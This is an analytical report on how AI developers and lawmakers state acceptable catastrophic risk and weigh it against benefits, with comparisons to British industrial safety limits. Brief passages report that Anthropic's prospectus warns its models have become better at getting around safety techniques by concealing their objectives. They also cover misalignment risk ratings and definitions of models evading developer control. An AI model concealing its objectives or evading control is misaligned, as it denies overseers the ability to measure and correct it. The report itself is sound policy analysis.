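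Anthropic also revised a risk rating in retrospect. The Next Web reported that the company's filters against help with biological weapons had not run on its human feedback platforms between May 2025 and April 2026. About 50,000 people had access to those platforms and produced around 133 million exchanges. Anthropic's review found no clearly concerning misuse, but the company now rates the risk from its models in February as "low", not "very low" as it had published. Its February cost-benefit test relied on the earlier rating.

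The commentator thezvi, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, went through the August report section by section. Together with The Next Web's account, this commentary allows a comparison with February:

| | February 2026 | August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Sabotage or misalignment | Very low but not negligible | Low |
| Automated research | Very low | Low, with less confidence than before |
| Known kinds of chemical and biological weapons | Very low but not negligible; since corrected to low | Low but not negligible |
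| Cost-benefit test | Passed | Passed |

In February, Anthropic wrote that the discussion of benefits might become "more load-bearing" if risks rose. The new examples in the August version, as listed by thezvi, include the delayed release of the Mythos Preview model, Anthropic's refusal to let governments use its models for mass surveillance or autonomous weapons, its support for state safety laws and its research on how AI affects jobs. But these mostly extend the February themes of setting a good example, reducing risk and informing the public. The list contains no figures, and thezvi mentions no argument that the benefits had grown enough to offset the higher risk. Thezvi wrote of the conclusion, "They would think that," since the company can't be objective about its own existence. Thezvi also acknowledged that there is a case on both sides.

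An unchanged conclusion doesn't prove that Anthropic was careless. If the benefits were a thousand times the expected harm in February, and the expected harm then rose tenfold, the benefits would still be a hundred times larger. With a margin that wide, nobody would need to revise the benefit side. But the text would read the same if the margin were narrow and nobody had rechecked it. thezvi also doubts that "very low", "low" and "medium" have strict definitions.

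Anthropic counts some benefits in another document, its *2026 Public Benefit Report* (2026). In the foreword, Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, writes that Claude helped the World Health Organization's Africa office produce its reports on an Ebola outbreak in under an hour instead of up to a day. She also writes that people had used Claude to find more than 33,000 serious security flaws in widely used software. These figures are closer to benefits than a discount is. To use them in a risk-benefit determination, Anthropic would still have to estimate what the faster reports changed for patients, or how many of the flaws attackers would have exploited. It would also have to subtract what people could have achieved with a competitor's model.

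On the risk side, Anthropic went further in August than adjectives. According to thezvi, it estimated the chance that someone builds and uses a novel biological weapon far worse than COVID-19, in three steps:

1. Each threat actor has a 1–10% chance of making an attempt.
2. Each attempt has a 1–10% chance of success.
3. A successful weapon has a 5–20% chance per decade of being released, on purpose or by accident.

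For a single actor, multiplying the probabilities of these steps gives a risk between 1 in 200,000 and 1 in 500. thezvi quotes overall figures of 1 in 20,000 to 1 in 50 per decade, which correspond to ten such actors.

The report also estimates that a 1% yearly chance of an event as damaging as COVID-19 could mean hundreds of billions of dollars in expected damage. Anthropic expects a novel weapon to do at least ten times as much damage as COVID-19. If "hundreds of billions" means $200 billion, Anthropic's range of probabilities implies an expected harm of $1 billion to $400 billion a year.

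Readers can dispute each step of such an estimate. thezvi objects that large states would be more likely to try if they expected to succeed, and that the historical record makes accidental release seem more likely than Anthropic allows. Nobody could have made either objection if Anthropic had only called the risk "low". But the estimate covers the total likelihood of the catastrophe, not how much Claude adds to it. Claude's benefits only have to outweigh the added risk, and thezvi's account again describes that risk with a word rather than a number.

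### What outside reviewers check

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models for dangerous abilities, reviewed the February report's section on automated research and found that Anthropic had not adequately supported its conclusion that the risk was very low. Anthropic's usual tests had become too easy to be informative, so it relied mainly on a survey of 16 staff members, according to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*. The company hoped to show that Claude couldn't automate research in general by showing that it couldn't easily do an entry-level researcher's job.

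METR objected that the survey's sample was small, its questions were too coarse, and people are poor at answering such surveys accurately. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". It also overlooked the possibility that AI could speed up research considerably, and so add to the danger, well before AI could replace researchers.

METR nevertheless agreed that the risk was very low, because other evidence had appeared since the model's release. It would probably have disagreed based on the report's evidence alone. Inadequate support for a rating, even a correct one, also matters for the cost-benefit test, because Anthropic assumes there that all the risks are low.

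In October, METR published *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), which covers the August report. The reviewers describe their work as relatively lightweight and based solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could veto or redact the review, but the reviewers state that it redacted nothing and that they changed none of their conclusions.

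Both of these reviews concern risk. Under the policy, external reviewers judge whether the information is adequate and the analysis rigorous, and recommend ways to reduce risk. They may disagree with any key claim, which could include the claim that benefits exceed costs. But the policy requires them to have expertise in dangerous capabilities, and an expert in detecting deceptive models may have no special knowledge of a model's medical value. The policy requires a full external review when a report covers a model past the automated-research threshold and redacts important information. The Long-Term Benefit Trust can also require one, but The Next Web reported that the Trust had not done so for the August report.

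### Other developers' frameworks

Other large developers have published frameworks that rely on capability thresholds. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 sets "High" and "Critical" capability levels in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement. It defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. This definition gives a minimum for H, the harm in the break-even formula, but no value for p, the probability of that harm.

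OpenAI also allowed itself to relax its safeguards if another developer released a comparably dangerous system without comparable safeguards. It would have to acknowledge the change publicly, keep its safeguards stronger than the competitor's, and judge that the change would not meaningfully raise the overall risk of severe harm. Google DeepMind similarly warned in its February 2025 Frontier Safety Framework that it might adopt some measures only if other developers adopted similar ones.

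Meta's Frontier AI Framework, published the same month, based its threshold on whether a model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic scenario. A dangerous ability therefore counts for less once someone else's model has it, which makes the competitor allowance part of the threshold itself. Meta also wrote that the potential benefits to society were the reason for developing advanced AI, but it did not estimate them.

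xAI came closest to a numerical limit. In its Risk Management Framework of August 2025, it set a ceiling on how often a model may answer a set of restricted questions: fewer than 1 in 20. It called this a criterion for accepting risk, but the figure is a failure rate on a test. To turn it into a chance of catastrophe, one would have to know how many people ask such questions with harmful intent, how many would keep trying after a refusal, and how far an answer would get them. With 20 independent attempts at a 1 in 20 failure rate, for example, a persistent user would have about a 64% chance of at least one answer.

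*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (December 2025) graded developers' frameworks against criteria drawn from risk management in safety-critical industries. Every provider scored below 25% on defining risk tolerances. These scores measure what a company has written down, so a low-scoring company could still be cautious in practice. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced technology, called for quantitative thresholds in summer 2026.

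### Personal estimates and remarks

People who work at these companies have been more willing to give numbers. Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, put the chance that AI could kill humanity within the next decade at more than 10%, according to *Anthropic warns AI may pose ‘existential risks to humanity’ in IPO filing* (The Straits Times, 2026). *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Dario Amodei, the company's chief executive, has put the probability that AI destroys humanity at 10% to 25%.

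Hubinger's 10% estimate, spread evenly over ten years, comes to about 1% a year. That is roughly 100 times the yearly risk of death that the British nuclear industry treats as unacceptable for a member of the public. Hubinger's working at Anthropic doesn't show that he finds this risk acceptable. He might expect other companies to build advanced AI anyway, and think the danger would be greater without safety researchers inside the leading ones.

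The estimates don't contradict Anthropic's "low" ratings either. Hubinger and Amodei were talking about AI in general, including systems not yet built, while a Risk Report covers one company's models up to a given date. But if Amodei's estimate is right, most of the danger lies in future systems, and the risk-benefit determination includes Anthropic's acceleration of those systems only as a caveat of unknown size.

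Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, came nearer to stating a tolerance in October 2026, when he remarked that the world should accept "some bad things" from AI but not catastrophic risk. As a description of priorities, this is easy to agree with. As a limit, it is either impossibly strict or incomplete. No developer can show that a frontier model has zero chance of contributing to a catastrophe, so a literal reading would forbid releases that OpenAI makes regularly. If Altman meant that the risk should be very small, he left open how small, and whether a more useful system could justify more of it. The remark also leaves open how many "bad things" the benefits would justify. (Public reaction to the statements of that autumn is a separate matter.)

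### Decisions to wait

When a developer holds back a model, its reasons could show how it weighs what it gives up against the danger. In August 2026, Axios reported that OpenAI was slowing the release of an upcoming model, Astra, because it couldn't rule out critical cyber capabilities. OpenAI could apply that capability threshold without estimating the model's value to customers. In September, it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra for failing to meet its safety bar.

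OpenAI also put its largest planned training run on hold while it checked its safeguards after an incident with an internal research model, according to a letter to Anthropic from Rep. Casar's office. In the letter, the office asks whether Anthropic will put comparable training runs or releases on hold until METR has completed its own review of incidents at Anthropic. A useful answer would cover who would lose what from such a pause and how much safer it would make people.

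Anthropic announced a pause of its own on 30 November 2026. Amodei said that the company had delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, to January, to improve security and alignment. He said that no incident had prompted the decision and that smaller-scale research would continue. He did not say how much risk Anthropic expected the delay to remove, or what the company and its users would lose by waiting.

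Forecasters at the AI Futures Project modelled the delay as postponing dangerous AI capabilities by a median of two to three days. If the delay lasts six weeks, each day of waiting postpones those capabilities by only about an hour and a half. The effect may be this small partly because other research continues, both at Anthropic and elsewhere.

The estimate covers only part of what Anthropic hoped to gain. The forecasters measured when dangerous capabilities would arrive, but better security might prevent the theft of a model even if that date does not change. They also measured the gain as extra time, and a few days could matter a great deal or hardly at all, depending on how people use them. To judge whether the delay was worthwhile, a reader would need to know how much both effects reduce the chance of catastrophe and how much six weeks' access to a better model is worth. That access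 might be worth little, since customers keep the existing models in the meantime. If so, the main drawback of the pause may be that Anthropic loses ground to its competitors, which the company considers a loss to the public as well as to itself.

### The prospectus

Companies that sell shares to the public have to disclose their finances and the risks to their business in the same document. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus for its planned share sale, became public on 26 October 2026. Ortutay (2026), in *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI*, counted 93 pages of risk factors in the 335-page filing. SpaceX's filing had 38 pages of risk factors out of more than 250.

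Anthropic warns in the prospectus that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", and Nolan notes that it acknowledges this concern within its own organisation. Anthropic also warns that its models have become better at getting around some safety techniques, including by concealing their objectives, so its ability to measure how well they behave may decline. In a letter to prospective shareholders, the founders write that anything as powerful as AI "can be used for ill as well as good", and that they founded Anthropic largely to help the world get the benefits and avoid the harms.

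The prospectus reports the company's revenue and losses in dollars, but the passages on catastrophe that Nolan and Ortutay quote contain no probabilities. Those passages serve to disclose what could hurt investors, as securities law requires, rather than to make a risk-benefit determination. Anthropic warns that its models might develop too fast for adequate safety measures, which could lead to safety incidents, regulation and damage to its reputation, and "could adversely affect our business".

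This way of counting harm makes sense for an investor, but it leaves out most of the harm to everyone else. Someone who buys $10,000 worth of shares can lose at most $10,000, however bad the disaster is for the company. If the disaster has a 1 in 100 chance of happening in a year, that investor's expected loss is at most $100, which a modest increase in the share price would cover. If a disaster with the same probability would kill a million people, the expected harm to the public is $142 billion at the official American value of a statistical life. Revenue similarly understates the benefits, because it leaves out whatever users gain beyond what they pay.

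Insurance normally makes a company pay for some of the harm it could cause others, because the insurer charges a premium that reflects how likely and how costly a disaster would be. A premium for catastrophic AI risk would be a published, or at least discoverable, price set by someone with money at stake. But Anthropic warns that no single insurer, and perhaps not even the whole industry, may be able to cover the harm from a catastrophic AI incident.

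## What do governments state when they regulate, permit or use AI?

Lawmakers who regulate advanced AI have mostly set numbers only for how severe a harm must be to count as a catastrophe. They leave developers, officials or courts to decide what probability of such harm is acceptable, and they seldom require anyone to state what a model's benefits are worth.

### California's definition of a catastrophe

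California's SB 53, enacted in September 2025, set the pattern. The text in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025) defines a catastrophic risk as "a foreseeable and material risk" that a developer's frontier model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage or loss, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user.

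The definition sets no minimum probability for a "material" risk. At the official American value of a statistical life, 51 deaths come to about $724 million. The break-even benefit is therefore $7.2 million a year if "material" means a yearly chance of 1 in 100, and about $7,200 a year if it means 1 in 100,000. The definition also sets no upper limit on deaths, so an incident that kills 51 people and one that kills a million fall into the same category.

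SB 53 lets developers choose their own thresholds for catastrophic risk. A developer with more than $500 million in yearly revenue must publish a framework that describes how it decides whether a model's capabilities could pose such a risk. When it releases a new model, it must also summarise its risk assessments and their results, and list the model's supported languages and intended uses. It does not have to state the expected benefits of those uses.

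In its findings, the legislature mentions benefits to medicine, wildfire forecasting and climate science, and calls for interventions that "balance the technology's benefits and the potential for material risks". Legislators did this balancing themselves when they chose to require disclosure instead of licences and to spare smaller companies. They gave no figures for it, and they did not require developers to weigh benefits against risks for each model.

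SB 53 also prohibits developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or how they manage it, unless the statements were reasonable and made in good faith. The law has no similar rule for claims about benefits, so a company that wanted to make a release look worthwhile would be safer under this law exaggerating the benefits than understating the risk.

SB 53 uses a stricter baseline than some company frameworks. It excludes the risk from information that people could find in similar form in a source "other than a foundation model", so a developer can't discount a dangerous answer on the grounds that a competitor's model would have given the same one.

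AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) groups California with New York and Illinois, which have also enacted laws based on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting.

### From reporting a risk to blocking a model

In October 2026, Anthropic confirmed that it was circulating a draft federal bill that used California's figures for a different purpose. The draft would let the government block a model that imminently risked killing or injuring more than 50 people or causing more than $1 billion in damage, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Pitches AI Safety Bill to Lawmakers* (2026). The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?* (2026) reported that a judge in Washington, DC, would decide. Officials would also have to show that no alternative could prevent the catastrophe, according to Novara Media's *Rogue AI Must Threaten 50 Lives Before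 Being Shut Down, Anthropic Suggests* (2026).

Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, answered critics by saying that the thresholds came directly from California law. The numbers did, but California uses them to decide what developers must assess and report. If a reporting threshold is too low, developers do some unnecessary paperwork. A threshold for blocking models limits when the government can act, so setting it too high can leave the government unable to block a dangerous model.

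The word "imminent" probably limits that power more than the figure of 50 does. Suppose one model is almost certain to cause 60 deaths next week, and another has a 1 in 100 chance of causing a million deaths within the next three years. The second model's expected toll is 10,000 deaths, more than 160 times the first model's, but a judge could easily find that only the first threat is imminent.

Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, said that Anthropic's draft AI safety bill arguably made it legally harder than it already was to stop a dangerous release. Novara Media reported that the draft would also have prevented states from enforcing tougher safety laws. According to Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, Cimino acknowledged that it might be time to reconsider the thresholds, and Anthropic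 said it would revise the draft.

None of these accounts mentions a step for weighing the model's benefits. The requirement that no alternative be available protects benefits indirectly, because officials would have to try a narrower restriction before taking a useful model away from everyone. But that protection is the same for a trivial model as for one that thousands of hospitals depend on.

In June, Anthropic (2026) had proposed a broader plan, the *Advanced AI Framework*, under which developers would publish a risk report at least every six months, assessing the risk that remains after safeguards. One option would let an agency act if that assessment, or an independent one, found a "significant risk of catastrophic harm". The framework gives no probability for "significant". It also doesn't require risk reports to cover benefits, although Anthropic's own policy requires a risk-benefit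 determination in each of its reports. If Congress adopted the framework as written, the law would require other developers to disclose less about the tradeoff than Anthropic already does voluntarily.

### A bill with a benefit test

The July text of the US House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) comes much closer to writing the break-even formula into law. Reps. Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, led the original bill. The July text defines "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation" as enough mitigation to ensure that a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the probability and magnitude of both. Its definition of catastrophic risk is nearly the same as California's.

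Private organisations would apply this test. A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would license them as independent verification organisations, and every "very large" developer would have to hire one. A developer is very large if, over three years, it has had more than $5 billion in revenue and spent at least $10 billion on AI development. The verifier would report at least every six months on whether the developer's safeguards and risk monitoring were adequate. The developer would then publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report.

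The bill does not require any of these documents to contain an estimate of benefits. A verifier's report must cover the developer's safety framework, governance, risk monitoring and mitigation, any failures, and the corrective actions needed. The verifier must have some view of the benefits to conclude that mitigation is acceptable, because the definition depends on them. But it could publish that conclusion without stating that view, and the developer could redact commercial forecasts as trade secrets.

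Verifiers would also choose their own methods, subject to the Under Secretary's approval, and developers would choose their verifiers. In its June framework, Anthropic warns of "evaluator shopping", in which companies look for the most lenient evaluator. A benefit test gives companies another reason to shop around, because two verifiers who agree about a model's dangers could still reach opposite conclusions if one expects AI to cure more diseases.

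The test also compares a model's benefits with its risk, but doesn't compare the model with other options. In the invented example from earlier, a release with basic safeguards and one with strict safeguards would both pass, so the developer could choose the basic safeguards even though the strict ones would do more good overall.

Enforcement would also be difficult. The Under Secretary would have to revoke a verifier's licence if models it had approved failed to achieve acceptable mitigation, unless the verifier had spotted the problem and the developer had ignored its advice. Suppose a verifier approves a model with a 1 in 10,000 yearly chance of disaster, and the disaster happens. Unless the verifier had recorded its estimates of the risk and the benefits beforehand, the Under Secretary would struggle to tell whether the approval was a mistake or a sound judgement followed by bad luck.

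A developer that failed the test would not automatically have to withdraw its model. The penalties in the section on verification apply to developers that don't hire a verifier, don't give it access, don't report as required or make material misrepresentations. They do not apply to a developer merely because its model's risks outweigh the benefits.

The Secretary of Commerce would stop a model by issuing an emergency order, which depends on a different standard. *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026), from Rep. Trahan's office, describes the benefit comparison as the benchmark for verifiers and "imminent catastrophic risk" as the basis for emergency orders. The Secretary would have to give the facts and main reasons behind an order, but would not have to consider what users would lose. The Secretary could therefore suspend a model whose benefits far exceeded its risks, but not one that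 failed the benefit test without posing an imminent danger.

An emergency decision can reasonably leave out benefits, because estimating them takes time and a short suspension loses only a small part of a model's lifetime value. This reasoning becomes weaker the longer the suspension lasts.

The bill also defines "imminent" more loosely than the word suggests, to cover any "present or impending" catastrophic risk. Read literally, this includes a risk that exists now even if the disaster itself is years away. A model that already gave terrorists useful help with a weapon they would need three years to build could therefore pose an "imminent" risk.

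By December 2026, Congress had two more proposals and a revised FRONTIER Act, which Trahan put forward without Obernolte as a formal sponsor. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the three. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies, let the Commerce Secretary block a release that seemed unacceptably dangerous, and let a government body limit how fast capabilities grow. The revised FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards.

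Hashim and colleagues describe the grounds for blocking a model in terms of danger and safety standards, and mention no duty to weigh benefits. A Secretary deciding whether a danger is "unacceptable" may well consider benefits anyway. The government would then be making the same unstated judgement that companies make now, although voters would know which official had made it.

### Acceptable risk in Europe

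The EU AI Act, which became law in 2024, requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic risks", its term for risks of large-scale harm to health, safety, rights or society. It sets no maximum probability for these harms. Developers can show that they comply by following a voluntary Code of Practice, published in July 2025, which gives more detail.

Under the Code's chapter on safety and security, developers write their own acceptance criteria. For each systemic risk, a developer normally defines tiers based on what a model can do, and explains how it will use them to judge whether the risk is acceptable. These tiers are mostly capability thresholds, much like those developers already publish. Estimates of the risk itself are optional. The developer must leave a safety margin for errors and uncertainty, and may go ahead with a model only if it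 finds the risks acceptable.

The European Commission's AI Office sees more of a developer's reasoning than the public does. In a report to the office on each model, the developer must justify in detail why it finds the risks acceptable, state the conditions under which that justification would fail, and explain how it made the decision. The developer has to publish a summary of its framework and model reports only if publication is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks, and it may remove sensitive commercial information.

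The developer does not have to include benefits among the reasons it gives. The AI Office could ask whether benefits influenced a tier, but a reader of the public summary might have no way to find out.

Under the AI Act, the Commission can ask a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model where that is "necessary and appropriate". The Act does not explicitly require the Commission to weigh the model's benefits when it decides this. However, EU law generally requires official measures to be proportionate, so a developer that challenged a recall could argue that the Commission had ignored what users would lose. The benefits might then be discussed publicly for the first time in court, after the Commission had acted.

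### What the official impact assessments counted

Governments also analyse their own rules before adopting them. The European Commission's 2021 impact assessment for the AI Act estimated the cost of complying with the rules for "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants. For an average system worth about €170,000, compliance would cost the supplier €6,000 to €7,000, and verifying it might cost another €3,000 to €7,500. Together, these costs are 5% to 9% of the system's value. Users would spend a further €5,000 to €8,000 a year on human oversight where it was needed.

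The assessment described the benefits of the rules mainly in words. The Commission expected fewer violations of safety and fundamental rights, more legal certainty and greater public trust, which would encourage people to use AI. It did not convert the harms the rules would prevent into a total that readers could compare with the compliance costs.

It could have published a break-even figure instead. If a euro is treated as a dollar and each prevented death is valued at $14.2 million, preventing one death for every thousand or so systems would justify the highest supplier cost of €14,500. Readers could have judged whether that was plausible for a medical system. The calculation is much less useful for recruitment software, where the main harm is discrimination, but it would have shown readers that the case for the rules depended on something other than lives saved.

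The assessment also left out the costs and benefits of the rules most relevant to catastrophic risk, the duties for developers of general-purpose models. Lawmakers added these duties in negotiations after the Commission's 2021 proposal, which contained none.

In 2024, the California Privacy Protection Agency analysed a package of privacy rules and estimated that they would directly cost businesses about $3.5 billion in the first year. It also estimated one benefit, a reduction in cybercrime losses of $1.5 billion in 2027, rising to $66.3 billion in 2036. The agency later narrowed the rules before adopting them in 2025.

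The package combined rules on automated decision-making with cybersecurity audits and risk assessments, and its estimated benefit of $66.3 billion came from preventing cybercrime. The expected gains from the rules on automated decisions, such as less discrimination and more control for consumers, were not quantified. The $66.3 billion is therefore not evidence that the benefits of regulating automated decisions exceed the costs.

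Under California's privacy law, a business that uses personal information in ways that pose a significant risk to privacy has to assess whether that risk outweighs the benefits to consumers, the business and the public. So a company in California may have to weigh the benefits of software that ranks job applicants, while SB 53 doesn't require it to weigh the benefits of a model that could help someone build a biological weapon. Businesses don't have to publish their privacy assessments or express the risks and benefits in common units.

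### When the government is the user

A government that uses AI itself has to judge whether a particular system is worthwhile, as a developer does before a release. In April 2025, the US Office of Management and Budget issued memorandum M-25-21, which covers federal agencies' use of "high-impact" AI, meaning AI whose output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect people's rights or safety.

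An agency must test such a system and complete an impact assessment before using it. The assessment records the system's purpose, expected benefit and costs, the quality of its data, and its possible effects on privacy and civil rights. It also includes the results of an independent review and names the official who accepts the risk. Neither SB 53 nor the EU Code requires developers to record benefits, risks and the responsible official in one document.

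But agencies can describe the expected benefit in words, and the memorandum sets no rule for comparing it with the risk. An agency could write that a tool will speed up benefit claims without estimating how much time it will save or how many people will wrongly lose their payments. The memorandum doesn't require agencies to publish the assessments.

Waivers come closer to an explicit tradeoff. An agency's chief AI officer can waive a required safeguard after finding in writing that it would increase overall risk to safety or rights, or that it would create "an unacceptable impediment to critical agency operations". An officer who gives the second reason is judging that the agency's work matters more than the safeguard's protection. The agency must report the waiver to the budget office and publish a summary with the justification, so a waiver may show outsiders more about how the agency weighs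 benefits than its compliance with other safeguards does.

Agencies also publish yearly inventories of their AI uses, with a short description of each system's purpose and expected benefits. The December 2024 inventories, compiled under an earlier memorandum with similar requirements, listed more than 1,700 uses. Agencies had classified 227 of these as affecting rights or safety, and had obtained extra time to meet the requirements for most of those 227. Many systems were therefore in use or under development before agencies had completed the required safeguards, though this doesn't show that the systems were harmful or that their benefits failed to justify the risks.

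The memorandum and the inventories contain little information about catastrophic risk. The memorandum doesn't apply to national security systems, and the Defense Department doesn't have to publish an inventory. The government's most dangerous uses of AI are therefore probably among those the public knows least about.

### Asking insurers to price a disaster

*We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster* (Carpenter, Douplitzky-Lunati and Purohit, 2026) proposes that the US government collect estimates of what severe AI events would cost. Carpenter, a professor of government at Harvard, and his co-authors model this on the Terrorism Risk Insurance Program, which Congress created after the September 11 attacks in 2001. Under that program, the government shares the cost of very large terrorist attacks with private insurers.

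Every year, the Treasury Department writes a scenario and asks insurers what it would cost them. In the 2026 scenario, terrorists hijack a cargo plane full of fuel and explode it over data centres in Virginia, while a cyberattack disables a large cloud provider. Treasury specifies the coordinates of the crash, the kinds of buildings affected and how long the cloud service stays down. Insurers estimate their total losses and how much they and the government would each pay. An outside organisation combines the answers before Treasury receives them.

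All but the smallest insurers have had to participate since 2017, and at least 90% of them respond. The program spends only $4 million to $7 million a year. In one modelled case, an attack on nuclear power plants releases a large amount of radioactive material and causes more than $240 billion in losses.

A similar exercise for AI would estimate part of the harm side of the tradeoff, the damage if the disaster happened (H in the break-even formula). It would not estimate the yearly chance of the disaster, p, because Treasury tells insurers to assume that the attack has taken place. The break-even benefit depends on that chance. If an AI disaster would also cost $240 billion, the break-even benefit is $24 million a year at a yearly chance of 1 in 10,000, and $2.4 billion at 1 in 100. The exercise also would not estimate B, what people gain from the AI systems that make the disaster possible.

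Even the estimate of H would be incomplete, because insurers are good at estimating claims, but many losses in a catastrophe would fall on uninsured people. Carpenter and his co-authors also acknowledge that AI disasters might be global and that one could set off others. They reply that insurers already estimate losses from cyberattacks and other events that AI might cause, and that many people in 2001 considered terrorism uninsurable too.

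Carpenter and colleagues also expect underwriting to calm exaggerated fears by giving less weight to the least plausible disasters. That would work if insurers had to estimate how likely each scenario was, as they do when they set a premium. An exercise that collects only the cost of a given scenario can't do this, since an unlikely disaster can be as expensive as a likely one. Treasury could also ask insurers for a probability, or for the premium they would charge to cover the event.

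## Do other regulators that publish risk limits also say what the risk buys?

Regulators in other fields have published numerical risk limits for decades, but many haven't explained what people get in exchange for the risk. The American aviation limit of one catastrophic failure in a billion flight-hours doesn't include a figure for the value of flying, and the British nuclear limits don't include one for the value of electricity. Some officials have published more of the calculation, and the five cases below differ in how much of the benefit officials stated.

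| Case | Published number | Stated benefit | What outsiders can dispute |
|---|---|---|---|
| British industrial sites | Yearly risk of death for workers and neighbours | Named in words | The limits and the value of a prevented death |
| Passenger ships | Yearly chance of an accident of a given size | Ticket revenue | Whether revenue measures benefit, and each step of the calculation |
| Dutch flood defences | Yearly chance of a flood for each stretch of dike | Damage avoided, set against the cost of dikes | The damage estimates and the discount rate |
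| Treatments on England's health service | Price of a year of healthy life | Health gained by patients | How much health other patients lose |
| Natalizumab, a multiple sclerosis drug | Chance of a brain infection | Fewer relapses and slower disability | Whether the relief is worth the danger |

### What Britain's regulator means by "tolerable"

In his 1986 report on the public inquiry into Sizewell B, a proposed nuclear power station, Sir Frank Layfield recommended that the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's regulator of industrial safety, publish guidelines on tolerable risk. He thought the public had too little information to understand how HSE regulated nuclear plants. HSE published the guidelines in 1988 and revised them in 1992. The revised version, *The tolerability of risk from nuclear power stations*, defines a tolerable risk as one that people are willing to live with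 "so as to secure certain benefits", confident that somebody is controlling it properly. It distinguishes this from an acceptable risk, which people will take more or less as it is.

This definition includes benefits, but they are hard to see in the numbers. HSE set the upper limit for workers at a 1 in 1,000 risk of death per year because that was the most that any large group of British workers ordinarily accepted. Only fishermen and small groups such as divers and helicopter pilots faced more. For people who live near a large industrial plant, HSE made the limit ten times stricter, 1 in 10,000, and noted that this happened to equal the average risk of dying in a traffic accident. The lower limit, 1 in a million, roughly equals the risk of electrocution at home. HSE reasoned that a risk this small doesn't change how people behave, provided they get some benefit and someone takes proper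 precautions.

None of these limits depends on what a plant produces. In 2001, HSE valued preventing one death at about £1 million. At that value, a benefit of about £100 a year for each person exposed would have offset the risk at the upper limit for the public. HSE did not ask whether a plant's neighbours received that much.

One of the limits later became stricter for a reason unrelated to benefits. Michael Barnes, who led the next nuclear inquiry, at Hinkley Point, proposed a limit of 1 in 100,000 for the public. HSE kept 1 in 10,000 for industry in general but adopted Barnes's figure as a benchmark for new nuclear stations because it thought they could broadly achieve it. A reader who saw only the two numbers might wrongly conclude that HSE considered nuclear electricity a tenth as valuable as other industrial products.

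HSE's *Reducing risks, protecting people* (2001), which extended the nuclear framework to other industries, also sets a limit for large accidents. The chance that a major industrial site kills 50 or more people in one accident should not exceed 1 in 5,000 per year. HSE based this limit on Canvey Island, a group of industrial installations on the Thames. Parliament discussed reports on the danger there, and after some improvements ministers judged the remaining risk to be just tolerable. The ministers may well have considered what the installations were worth to the country. But HSE applied the same limit to other sites regardless of what they produced.

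### The rule between the limits

Between the upper and lower limits, British law requires companies to make risks "as low as reasonably practicable". The courts' interpretation comes from *Edwards v. National Coal Board* (1949), in which the court compared the size of a risk with the sacrifice, in money, time or trouble, needed to avert it. A company can refuse a safety measure only if the sacrifice would be grossly disproportionate to the reduction in risk.

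HSE's guide to cost-benefit analysis for its inspectors gives rules of thumb for "grossly" rather than a formula. To protect workers, a company may have to spend up to three times what the reduction in risk is worth. To protect the public, the factor is two for low risks and ten for high ones.

Suppose a chemical plant has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of an accident that would kill 20 people, and new valves would halve that chance. The valves would prevent an expected 0.01 deaths a year, worth £10,000 at HSE's 2001 value. The company would have to install them if they cost up to £20,000 a year with a factor of two, or up to £100,000 with a factor of ten.

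This calculation counts only the benefit of the valves. Whether the plant makes insulin or fireworks affects the result only if the valves reduce output, in which case HSE counts the lost production as a cost.

Most decisions don't involve even this much arithmetic, because HSE expects companies to start from established good practice. It presumes that somebody struck the right balance between cost and risk when the practice became official. This saves thousands of companies from repeating the same analysis, but anyone who wants to see how the balance was struck has to go back to the people who wrote the standard.

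### Where the benefits went

HSE does name the benefits for which people generally tolerate risks: employment, cheaper production, personal convenience, and infrastructure such as electricity, food and water supplies. It also says that electricity kills about one person in a million each year but saves many more lives by powering lighting, heating and life-support machines. Both the risk and the benefit here are counted in lives, so HSE could have tried to estimate how many are saved. It gave no figure, probably because few people doubt that electricity is worthwhile.

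The upper limits also don't force anyone to consider how much benefit would justify reaching them. HSE acknowledges that they "rarely bite". In 1999/2000, the yearly risk of death at work was about 1 in 13,000 in farming and related industries and 1 in 21,000 in construction, far below the limit of 1 in 1,000. HSE says public concern about a hazard often matters much more than the limits in deciding whether a risk is unacceptable.

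HSE describes some risks as intolerable "whatever the benefits" in its summary, but in the main text it allows an activity with risks above the limit to continue for "exceptional reasons". Benefits could be one of those reasons, and HSE doesn't explain how large they would have to be.

HSE concluded that Parliament and the public, rather than regulators, should weigh the benefits of nuclear power as a whole against its risks. This is sensible because safety inspectors have no mandate to choose a country's energy supply. But HSE's framework doesn't require Parliament to publish its assessment, so people can read the risk limit without seeing how the benefits and risks were weighed.

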